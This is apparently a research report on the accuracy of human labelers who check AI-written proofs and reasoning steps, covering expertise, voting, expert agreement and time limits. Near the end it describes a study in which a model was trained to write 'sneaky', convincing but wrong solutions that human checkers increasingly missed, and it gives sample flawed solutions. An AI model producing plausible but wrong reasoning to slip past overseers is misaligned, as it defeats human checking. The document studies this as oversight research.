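People who claim expertise are not always more accurate than people who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The task requires careful reading against written rules, though not mathematics. On the crowd platform Prolific, people who had listed "English language" as a skill scored 68.5%, and people who hadn't scored 69.0%. Linguistics students recruited locally scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language.

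The students' lead over the crowd workers wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104), because there were only seven students. Two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped. Hartmann suspects that many people on Prolific didn't realize that "English language" meant linguistics. So the study shows that a self-declared skill was useless for finding good labelers here, but it doesn't show that training in linguistics was useless.

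A real credential can also be too broad to show who will label accurately. The non-experts in GPQA were highly trained, but in other subjects. In FindTheFlaws, a doctor who hadn't yet registered and a surgical resident from abroad tied for the second-highest agreement with the medical answer key in a pool of nine, ahead of most of the fully licensed doctors. Each matched the key on 57.1% of questions but answered only 35, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 72%. In this sample, a full license didn't clearly distinguish the more accurate judges from the less accurate ones.

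Teaching experience doesn't guarantee skill at checking proofs. Weber cites a 2002 study by Knuth in which 16 well-qualified high-school teachers had serious difficulty doing this, and many accepted flawed arguments.

Performance on a closely related task may be a better guide to labeling accuracy. Before judging the four arguments, Selden and Selden's students tried to prove the theorem themselves. Two succeeded, and they were the only ones to explain that the argument starting from n = 3m proves the converse. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and one of them misread another argument because it resembled her own earlier mistake. But a vendor could easily test this by asking candidates to solve a problem before they mark someone else's solution.

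A test should also ask for the reason behind a verdict. In a 2005 study by Alcock and Weber, which Weber summarizes, 13 mathematics majors read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two gave a legitimate mathematical reason. A test that recorded only "valid" or "invalid" would have marked all six correct.

DeepMind screened its labelers by performance and accepted 21 of 91 candidates. Liang and colleagues, who built MathDebugger, also screened theirs by performance. Neither project reports how the rejected candidates would have labeled the main dataset, so the size of the benefit from screening is unknown.

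### Can several cheap labelers replace one expert?

If three people each judge a step as correct or incorrect, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three labelers work independently and each is right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. With five such labelers, this rises to about 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Voting favors the answer labelers tend to give, so it lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time.

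Voting also helps little when people are only slightly better than chance, because they are close to the break-even point. In the Loughborough sample, 55% of students rejected the argument about remainders. If that rate is typical, a majority of three students would reject it about 58% of the time. Reaching 95% would take more than 200 students, even if their errors were independent, whereas the 12 mathematicians were accurate enough without a vote.

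An average accuracy of 75% can also hide steps on which nearly everyone is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 steps are easy, and each labeler gets them right 90% of the time. The other 20 depend on a common misconception, and each labeler gets them right only 15% of the time. The average is still 75%:

| | One labeler | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy steps | 90% | 97% |
| 20 hard steps | 15% | 6% |
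| All 100 steps | 75% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises by 4 points instead of 9, and accuracy on the hard steps falls. Overall accuracy would not exceed 80% no matter how many labelers were added.

Real labelers do make the same errors. Selden and Selden's students would have accepted the argument that assumes its conclusion by four votes to two, with two unsure. Hartmann combined the votes of 48 people, a mix of local students and self-declared experts, whose accuracy averaged about 70%. Each comment received about 13 votes. If their errors had been independent, the majority should have been right at least 94% of the time, but it was right only 86.2% of the time. One local student alone scored 95.7%, though on a subset of the comments.

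Part of the shortfall came from the instructions. Hartmann had told participants to count words such as "everyone" as plural, but many applied a more general rule in the same instructions and chose another category. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that annotators in an opinion-labeling project systematically misread their guidelines in a similar way. Collecting more votes can't correct an error that comes from the guidelines. Step labeling has the same problem when the rules for gaps or inherited errors are unclear.

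Experts, too, tend to get the same questions wrong. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 medical questions in FindTheFlaws, and they matched the answer key 52% and about 54% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 71 of the same questions, but they both missed 97. The answer key may have been wrong on some of these, and both clinicians had read the same GPT-4 explanation, which could have misled them in the same way.

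*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the coding of texts. Agreement between subject experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where AI models disagreed with one another, so the items that experts might be hired to settle tend to be difficult for them too.

The extreme case is a group of identical voters. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI checker voted eight times on each proof. Human reviewers found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight votes. If its votes were independent, a checker that missed half of all errors would miss the same error eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time. Human labelers are less alike than that, but a vendor makes them more alike by recruiting from one university and training everyone on the same examples.

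A majority vote also handles rare errors badly. Suppose 10 of 100 steps are wrong, and each labeler catches 40% of the wrong steps and falsely flags 3% of the correct ones. A majority vote of three labelers raises overall accuracy from about 91% to 93%, entirely by removing false alarms. It catches slightly fewer errors than one labeler would, 3.5 instead of 4. If one flag were enough to mark a step as wrong, the three would catch almost 8 of the 10 errors and also flag about 8 correct steps. An expert could then review those 16 steps, which may be a better use of cheap labels than a vote.

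Majority voting tolerates more labeler error when the task is to find the first error, because labelers who are wrong can pick different steps. Suppose each labeler finds the true first error 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six other steps at random. At least two of three labelers agree on the right step 35% of the time and on the same wrong step 17% of the time. All three disagree the other 48% of the time. If the researchers discard those cases, 68% of the remaining labels are right, compared with 40% for a single labeler. But with real labelers, the discarded solutions would probably be the hardest.

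### Arithmetic, proofs and research-level science

There is little reason to pay people with doctorates to label arithmetic steps. A careful non-expert can redo a calculation and get a definite answer, and even the students who struggled with proofs noticed many faults in the algebra. Two labelers are also less likely to make the same careless mistake than to share a misconception, so adding a second or third labeler should help. A qualification test matters more than a degree, because many people who volunteer for the work are not good at it.

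There is strong evidence that mathematical skill helps people label competition proofs accurately. Mathematicians reliably caught false claims and circular arguments that students missed, and took about the same time. The students often misjudged the same argument, so voting wouldn't have corrected their errors. It is less clear that labelers need a doctorate. Olympiad problems require little advanced theory, so an undergraduate who used to compete might mark them better than a statistician with a PhD, though nobody seems to have tested this.

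To label research-level science, the labeler needs to know the particular subfield. None of Weber's eight mathematicians specialized in number theory, and four of them couldn't decide whether one step in a published number-theory proof was justified. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of whether AI models can explain chemical effects, offers similar evidence. In 100 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers, the model recognized the relevant parts of a molecule and applied plausible chemistry, but picked the wrong part as the main cause. A chemist working without the source papers answered 60 of those 100 questions correctly, and most of the other 40 were outside his specialty.

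Several experts can sometimes make up for gaps in one another's knowledge. At least five of the eight chemists in ChemExplain chose the reference answer on 94.0% of the questions. But they were choosing among four explanations, and a labeler checking an original argument at the edge of a field has no such list. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) collected accounts from students, who described invented references as easy to catch and said flawed reasoning in unfamiliar subjects tended to go unnoticed. A non-expert who doesn't notice a flaw has no reason to ask for a specialist, so the decision to consult one has to depend on the solution's subject, not on whether the first labeler felt unsure.

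## How often do experts agree with one another?

Two experts who judge the same AI-written proof reach the same verdict about nine times in ten. When both reject it, they place the first error in the same step only about half the time. Both figures come from mathematics, and there is much less evidence for science.

### One calculus proof, 109 mathematicians

Experts can disagree even about simple mathematics. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Any research mathematician knows undergraduate calculus, so they probably differed in how much rigor they expected. A data vendor that recruits mostly pure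 mathematicians may therefore get stricter labels than one that recruits mostly applied mathematicians.

Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a flaw, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one. The difference in confidence could matter when two labelers settle a disagreement by discussion. They can check a real mistake together, but if one of them simply wants more detail, the more confident person may win without being right.

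Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, report more reassuring results. They showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

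AI models mostly write proofs in a conventional style, which should help experts agree. But many of those proofs are wrong, and experts may find it harder to agree that a plausible proof is wrong than that a valid one is correct.

### 13 olympiad contestants, 5,062 AI-written proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs by six AI models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The 13 judges, chosen for their competition record rather than a degree, had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it.

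Judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave a reason. They were to pass any proof that would earn at least five of seven points in a competition, even if it had a small mistake or left out a case that was easy to handle. They were to fail a proof if it skipped heavy algebra or if a step described as trivial wasn't immediately obvious. Theorems could be cited without proof if they were easy to find online, for example on Wikipedia.

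Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 88% to 93%). Judges marked 43% of all proofs as correct. If the double-graded proofs had a similar share of correct proofs, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.80. DeepMind's labelers agreed almost as often on whole solutions, but their kappa was only 0.34.

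Judges could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the 90.4% agreement rate leaves out some of the hardest cases. Dekoninck and colleagues don't say how many. Judges could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. Since two judges disagreed on almost 10% of proofs, at least one of them must often have been wrong without realizing it.

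After the judges had evaluated several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them a summary of each proof written by OpenAI's o4-mini, along with a list of up to four possible problems but no verdict. Judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. They also withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini had to choose the best of several proofs.

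That check makes a large shift toward the model's opinion unlikely. But both judges of a proof may still have missed an error because o4-mini left it off its list, which would count as agreement in the study.

### Partial credit

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used harder material and a finer scale. Five AI models tried 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results. All the experts had a doctorate in mathematics or theoretical computer science, were studying for one, or had taken courses at that level. They graded only problems in areas where they had published. Two experts graded each problem independently whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

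Gonzalez and colleagues give no agreement rate in their description of this procedure, but experts could easily disagree when applying its scoring rules. The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passes with 0.9 or more. A proof gets 0.9 if it has one small oversight and 0.75 if it has one small, isolated error. It can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the grader thinks its flaw is a missing explanation or a mistake.

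One of the problems concerns a network in which any set of exactly half the points has many neighbors. A typical proof needs the same guarantee for larger sets, which holds because a larger set contains one of the right size and has at least as many neighbors. A proof that omits this reason scores 0.9 under the rubric if the reason is clearly implied, and 0.75 if the writer seems to have assumed that the guarantee covers larger sets directly. Two graders can notice the same omission but give opposite verdicts because they interpret the writer's intention differently.

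Graders also didn't always follow the rubric, which allowed proofs to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. Gonzalez and colleagues report that graders often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof cited an advanced theorem for a central step.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written competition proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7. More than 40% of the proofs received independent scores from two experts. If the two scores differed by more than one point, the experts had to discuss the proof and agree on whether it was wrong (0), made partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7). The researchers attribute the smaller differences to ambiguous wording and subjective judgment, even though the experts had a marking scheme for every problem.

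An AI model had written those marking schemes, and the experts who reviewed them found a recurring weakness. The schemes usually gave partial credit for steps of the official solution. If a proof took another route and established something weaker but still valuable, the scheme didn't specify how many points that was worth, so each grader had to decide alone.

In *GTBench* (2026), a test of AI models on graph theory, the same two experts agreed less about graduate-level proofs when the models had been told to reason step by step. Their kappa was 0.48 for those proofs, compared with 0.77 for proofs written without special prompting. The researchers say the experts set the boundaries of partial credit differently.

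Experts seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria, marking yes or no for each. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 decisions, with a kappa of 0.82. Exam answers are also easier to judge than graduate proofs, so the yes-or-no format may explain only part of the agreement.

Raw agreement percentages from these projects aren't directly comparable, because the share of proofs that pass varies so much. It was 21.6% in ProofBench, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), and 43% in the Open Proof Corpus.

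### Agreement on the first wrong step

The best evidence on step labels comes from *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, the study with an AI checker that voted eight times on each proof. To test the checker, the researchers had experts mark 600 AI answers to university textbook exercises, 100 from each of six subjects. The experts had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications.

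A second expert independently marked 180 of the answers. Both experts had a reference solution and saw each answer divided into the same numbered steps. Neither knew which model had written the answer or how the checker had voted. A third expert decided the cases where they disagreed, had low confidence, or found the answer impossible to judge.

| What the two experts had to agree on | Agreement | 95% interval |
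|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was acceptable | 89.4% | 84.9–93.1% |
| The first wrong step, when both rejected it | 52.8% | 43.2–62.1% |
| The same step or a neighboring one | 76.9% | 68.5–84.1% |

Kappa for the verdict was 0.77, close to the estimate for the Open Proof Corpus, although the problems and the graders' backgrounds were quite different. The step figures are less certain because both experts rejected only about 90 of the 180 answers.

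A first-error label includes a verdict on the answer and, if the answer is rejected, the first wrong step. Experts accepted about 48% of answers, so both would have accepted roughly 43% and both would have rejected roughly 47%. They named the same step in just over half of the answers they both rejected. Two experts would therefore give the same label for about 67% of answers, compared with 89% for the verdict alone.

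The measured rate of agreement also depends on what researchers count. Suppose one expert puts the first error in a ten-step proof at step 4, and another puts it at step 7. Their agreement is 100% if researchers compare only whether the proof contains an error, and 0% if they compare where the first error is. If researchers compare individual steps, agreement is 75%, because the steps that both experts labeled are 1 to 4, and they disagree only on step 4.

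The researchers also compared the final expert verdicts with the AI checker's votes:

| Votes that found no error | Share of all answers | Experts accepted | Experts found a substantive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

Answers with one dissenting AI vote out of eight were four times as likely to contain a substantive error as answers with none. A project with little expert time could therefore send experts only the 26% of answers with split votes. It would still miss some errors, because about 3.2% of all answers passed every vote but contained a substantive error (7.5% of 42.3%). That is more than the 2.4% that had an error and only one vote against them. The study doesn't report whether experts disagreed with one another more often when the AI votes were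 split.

### Physics, medicine and scientific papers

The closest comparison in science is the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues. Agreement on the first wrong step was also far lower there than agreement on whether there was an error. Both rates were lower than in the textbook study, but with only 18 solutions, the difference could easily be chance.

In other scientific studies, experts judged something besides steps. *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, used PhD-level annotators to refine its questions. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 among three evaluators. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with more than two people and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

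In *MedTutor* (2026), two board-certified radiologists rated teaching material written by AI. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries, 0.49 for the relevance of the papers it had retrieved, and 0.05, barely better than chance, for the quality of its multiple-choice questions. The same two specialists did all three tasks, so a lack of medical training can't explain their low agreement on the questions. The researchers suspect that the guidelines for judging questions were too vague. Like kappa, alpha can also be low because raters gave almost every item a similar score.

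So there is little basis for saying whether chemists or biologists agree more or less than mathematicians about a step of reasoning.

### Which disagreements can clearer instructions prevent?

Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and improved the instructions where possible, but Dekoninck and colleagues say this couldn't fix the oversights. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a similar pattern in grading student proofs. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of solutions 86.7% of the time, and when they didn't, one of them had often missed an error.

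Such errors can be tiny. In one proof from the corpus, the model correctly showed that a sum S was at least 3, then wrote that 3 − S/3 was at least 2. It is at most 2, because a larger S makes the expression smaller. Everything before that was correct, and a reader who expects the inequality to point the right way could easily miss the error. A second reader might catch it, but no guideline would help, since every judge already knows that a reversed inequality is a mistake.

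Clearer instructions can do more when experts apply different standards of rigor, provided that someone has found the unclear cases first. Dekoninck and colleagues ran a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with two judges grading roughly 35% of them. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to cover the ambiguities that came up. The textbook study gave harmless flaws their own label, "correct with a non-substantive issue", so that a typo wouldn't lead one expert to reject an answer that another accepted.

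Experts will always have to use some judgment when they label steps. If a rule lets them call a step trivial only when it is "immediately obvious", for example, they still have to decide to whom it must be obvious. Worked examples would help more than a longer definition, but a new proof may not closely match any of them.

Unclear step boundaries are easier to fix. *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020) shows how much unclear boundaries can lower agreement in another kind of text, reviews of scientific papers. Annotators marked arguments in the reviews with an alpha of 0.86 for the type of argument, but 0.57 when the exact extent of each passage also counted. The textbook study avoided this problem by numbering the steps in advance. If the model hadn't marked its own steps, software split the answer at blank lines.

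An error can still spread over two paragraphs. Suppose paragraph 3 introduces "the smallest number with this property" without showing that any such number exists, and paragraph 4 draws a false conclusion from it. One expert may mark paragraph 3 for the missing justification, while another may mark paragraph 4 for the false conclusion. A rule such as "mark the earliest step that needs repair" would settle this case. In the textbook study, counting adjacent steps as a match raised agreement by 24 points, so a better rule about adjacent steps could have raised it by at most that much.

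In the other 23% of cases, the experts chose steps further apart, and many had probably found different errors. If a proof goes wrong in steps 4 and 9, one expert may mark step 4 while another misses that error and marks step 9. Both reject the proof, so the missed error lowers their agreement on the step but not on the verdict.

When labelers have to judge every step, steps that depend on an earlier error are hard to label consistently. A fixed rule removes most of the ambiguity, whichever rule the researchers choose, but it can also magnify an oversight. Suppose step 4 of a ten-step proof is wrong and all the later steps depend on it. If the rule is to mark dependent steps as incorrect, a labeler who misses the error will disagree with a careful colleague on seven of the ten steps, for an agreement rate of 30%. If the rule is to judge each later step on its own terms, the same oversight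 will make them disagree only on step 4, for an agreement rate of 90%.

### What 90% agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two labelers each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts are equally accurate, err independently, and agree on 90% of right-or-wrong judgments, each is correct about 95% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues made this calculation for their judges and estimated an individual error rate of 5%.

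That estimate is close to the best case. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, so their average error rate was at least 4.8%. Any proofs that both judged wrongly come on top of that:

average accuracy = 1 − (disagreement / 2) − (share that both got wrong)

With independent mistakes, both judges would be wrong on only about 0.3% of proofs. If they tend to make the same mistakes, accuracy could be much lower without any change in agreement:

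| Both judges wrong | Agreement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (independent mistakes) | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 85.2% |

The average also doesn't show how well judges catch errors. Suppose every disagreement in the Open Proof Corpus arose because one judge missed an error, and 57% of the proofs were flawed. Even if the judges' mistakes were independent, each would then have missed about 9% of the flawed proofs while wrongly rejecting none of the sound ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%.

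Experts appear to be less accurate at naming the exact step that is wrong. In the textbook study, two experts named the same step in 52.8% of the answers they both rejected. When they named different steps, at most one of them could be right, so their average accuracy on these answers can't be higher than about 76%. If their mistakes were independent and rarely fell on the same step, it would be about 73%, the square root of 0.528.

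These limits also affect the scores of AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, and Dekoninck and colleagues compare this with the 90.4% agreement between humans. But if about 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 95%, and a model could score 100% only by repeating the human mistakes.

Two labelers can make the same mistake, as the two clinicians in FindTheFlaws often did, but the usual quality checks can't show how often this happens. A third expert settled disagreements in QEDBench and the textbook study, and the coordinator reviewed them in the Open Proof Corpus. The textbook study also sent low-confidence cases to the third expert. But if both experts confidently passed a flawed proof, nobody checked it again.

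A small audit could estimate how often two labelers agree on a wrong verdict. A specialist would recheck 200 proofs on which two qualified labelers agreed, without seeing their verdicts and with enough time to find what both had missed. If the specialist found no wrong verdicts, researchers could be 95% confident that the labelers were both wrong on fewer than about 1.5% of the proofs they agreed on.

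## What does time pressure do to label accuracy?

Judges in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed mostly because one of them had overlooked an error. They might have caught some of those errors by reading more slowly, but many data workers don't have time to do that. Workers who don't have time to read the whole solution almost certainly miss errors. It is unclear how much each extra minute improves accuracy, because the documented limits apply to general data work, mostly rating chatbot answers, and everyone in OpenAI's main experiment on judging reasoning under time pressure had the same limit.

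### Three minutes to check an answer

In 2023, contractors auditing answers for Google's chatbot Bard had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to documents described in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) for Bloomberg. They worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, and judged answers on anything from drug doses to state laws without specific expertise. Under their guidelines, they were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and didn't need to do a "rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one example from the guidelines, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and raters were to treat this as a minor error.

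A rater who accepted a wrong date was therefore sometimes following instructions. Someone labeling reasoning steps has to be stricter, because one wrong number can make every later step wrong.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by Appen, warned Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this. It also said that some of the worried workers may have been rating tone or presentation, that ratings don't directly affect its models' output, and that its suppliers decide hours and tasks. None of these replies contradicts the three-minute deadline.

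A rater at GlobalLogic told The Guardian that her timer went from 30 minutes a task to 15 about six months after she started in early 2024. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. The change made her doubt the quality of her own work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the newspaper's report.

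If each task had one response, the cut more than halved her checking time. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. That leaves 28 minutes for checking under the old timer and 13 under the new one. If a response had 20 claims worth checking, her time per claim would have fallen from 84 seconds to 39.

Workers made similar complaints in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those, or over a third of everyone surveyed, felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% of all respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they didn't have enough time, and 33% did so frequently every week.

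Letting raters skip a task can protect accuracy if the task then goes to someone with more time. But in late 2024, GlobalLogic's raters lost the option of skipping questions beyond their expertise, so some may have had to guess quickly about things they didn't understand.

The table adds four limits that workers described to the union and TechEquity:

| Work | Time per task | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
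| Auditing Bard answers for Google | as little as 3 minutes | internal documents, 2023 |
| Fact-checking for Google through the subcontractor Digitive | 5 minutes | a worker, 2025 |
| Reviewing videos at Telus, some possibly three hours long | 5 minutes | a worker, 2025 |
| Grading essay-length text on Outlier | about 5 minutes | a former worker, 2025 |
| Rating responses of about 500 words at GlobalLogic | 15 minutes, down from 30 | a rater, 2025 |
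| Trying to make a model misbehave on Outlier | 2 hours, unpaid if the attempt failed | a former worker, 2025 |

These workers all described general rating or testing, not marking reasoning steps. Vendors may well allow more time for a proof, but their customers also have reasons to want the work done quickly. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager of Google rating projects telling staff to "get your times down or you won't have a job", because the company hadn't yet won the contract.

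Workers blame bad instructions as well as time pressure. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. More time wouldn't help much if labelers spent it rereading guidelines that contradict each other.

### The five-minute rule in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a better guide to what happens when experts check difficult technical material quickly, though its reviewers judged whole questions and answers, not individual steps. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading AI models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose submissions to review in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three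 reviews, mainly to help its contributor improve it. In the second, organizers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. The public set has 2,500.

Every question came with a detailed written solution, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint) didn't require reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than about five minutes. The number of submissions helps explain why. Reviewing each of the 13,000 questions once would take about 1,080 hours at five minutes per question, or 19,500 hours at 90 minutes, the average time for marking a solution in Hard2Verify.

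In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the official answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

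The exam's makers ran their own checks and revised the preprint in September 2025, putting the error rate at 18%. They also invited corrections from the public after releasing the exam, and have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The physicists who examined 99 of the exam's physics questions faulted 16 of the official answers, a rate close to the makers' 18%. FutureHouse's 29% may be higher partly because it includes misleading answers as well as wrong ones.

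Even the lowest of these estimates means that many faulty answers got past reviewers with graduate degrees. The exam's design could have produced a high error rate even without the five-minute rule, so the rule may not be the cause.

The reason is how the project selected difficult questions. A model "failed" a question when its answer differed from the official one. If the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would fail, and the question would count as difficult. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them passed the difficulty test. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, before a reviewer had seen any. The real share is unknown, and some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, but a small error rate among submissions could easily become a large one among the questions that passed.

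Contributors also had a financial incentive to submit questions that the models would get wrong. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. The money attracted experts, but it also rewarded questions on which models were marked wrong for any reason.

Reviewers had to remove these faulty questions, and five minutes is very little time to find a mistake in an unfamiliar derivation. But nobody gave other reviewers an hour with the same submissions, so we can't tell from this case how many more errors they would have found. Some wrong answers may also have been beyond the reviewers' knowledge, and rereading would not have exposed those.

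### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgments of AI reasoning under a much stricter time limit. They trained OpenAI models to write solutions to grade-school problems that a smaller model could check. To find out whether people would also find these solutions easier to check, they had 75 contractors judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds per solution.

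The contractors couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They had instructions to guess from what they had read if they ran out of time before reading everything. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. OpenAI paid them for completing the work and didn't tell them whether their verdicts were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

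Forty-five seconds can be too short to read the question and solution. One example in the paper asks for the total weight of a container of animals. Its question and solution come to about 240 words, not counting the arithmetic, so reading them once at an ordinary pace would take a minute. The solution also contains the phrase "since the pink frog is a green toad". The two animals weigh the same, so the slip doesn't affect the math, but the contractor has to work that out within the same 45 seconds.

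In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds per solution. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had received only light training on worked mathematics, but made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained solely to reach the right answer. That model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing later became largely unintelligible. The increase in errors has at least two possible causes: the solutions were less clear, and they were also longer, so contractors could read less of each one in the time allowed.

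Training the model to satisfy the smaller checker largely avoided the problem. By the final round, contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although it solved more problems correctly. A buyer might therefore get more accurate labels from clearer solutions without giving labelers more time.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained the model to play a "sneaky" role, in which it wrote convincing but wrong solutions. Their mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. In an early example, the model works out how long someone spent on three exams and makes three errors in a few lines:

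- 45 + 90 = 110 (it is 135);
- 3 × 60 = 150 (it is 180);
- 150 − 110 = 33 (it is 40).

A later example contains just one error. Two people have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The model divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the wrong number. A labeler who notices that 3 gallons cover 1,200 square feet will catch the error immediately, but one who only checks whether the solution sounds plausible will probably miss it.

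In a pilot with a one-minute limit, ten contractors caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions at first, but a smaller share in later rounds. Almost all of these solutions were wrong, so the contractors were accepting more false reasoning. The researchers warn that the pilot was flawed because contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Practice probably doesn't explain the decline, since it should have made people better at catching errors, but fatigue could explain some of it.

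The pilot and the main experiment had different time limits, but they also used different solutions and a different order, so comparing them wouldn't show how the extra 15 seconds affected accuracy.

### A short limit mainly lets errors through

A labeler who runs out of time before finding an error is likely to answer "no error", so time pressure should produce more false acceptances than false rejections. In a simple model for estimating how large this effect could be, a labeler needs one minute to check each step of a ten-step solution, catches 90% of the errors they reach, and never flags a correct step. A flawed solution has one error, which is equally likely to be in any step.

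| Time limit | Errors caught | Accuracy if half of solutions are flawed | Accuracy if one in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 45% | 72.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 minutes | 18% | 59% | 91.8% |

Halving the time limit halves the share of errors that labelers catch. If only one solution in ten is flawed, overall accuracy falls by less than five points, so a vendor that monitors only overall accuracy could cut the time limit without realizing that labelers now miss more than half of the errors.

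Real labelers probably don't work so mechanically. Some will skim the whole solution instead of checking the first half properly, and others will reject anything they haven't finished. Labelers who read carefully until time runs out will miss mostly late errors, while those who skim will miss errors throughout, especially small ones like the paint calculation. In first-error labeling, a researcher could tell these two habits apart by checking whether the missed errors cluster near the end.

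### How long careful checking takes

The time people need depends heavily on the material:

| Material | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school solution, OpenAI's 2024 experiment | 45 seconds | maximum allowed |
| Greatest-common-factor solution, PRM800K | about 4.5 minutes | one recorded example |
| Question in Humanity's Last Exam | about 5 minutes | point at which full checking became optional |
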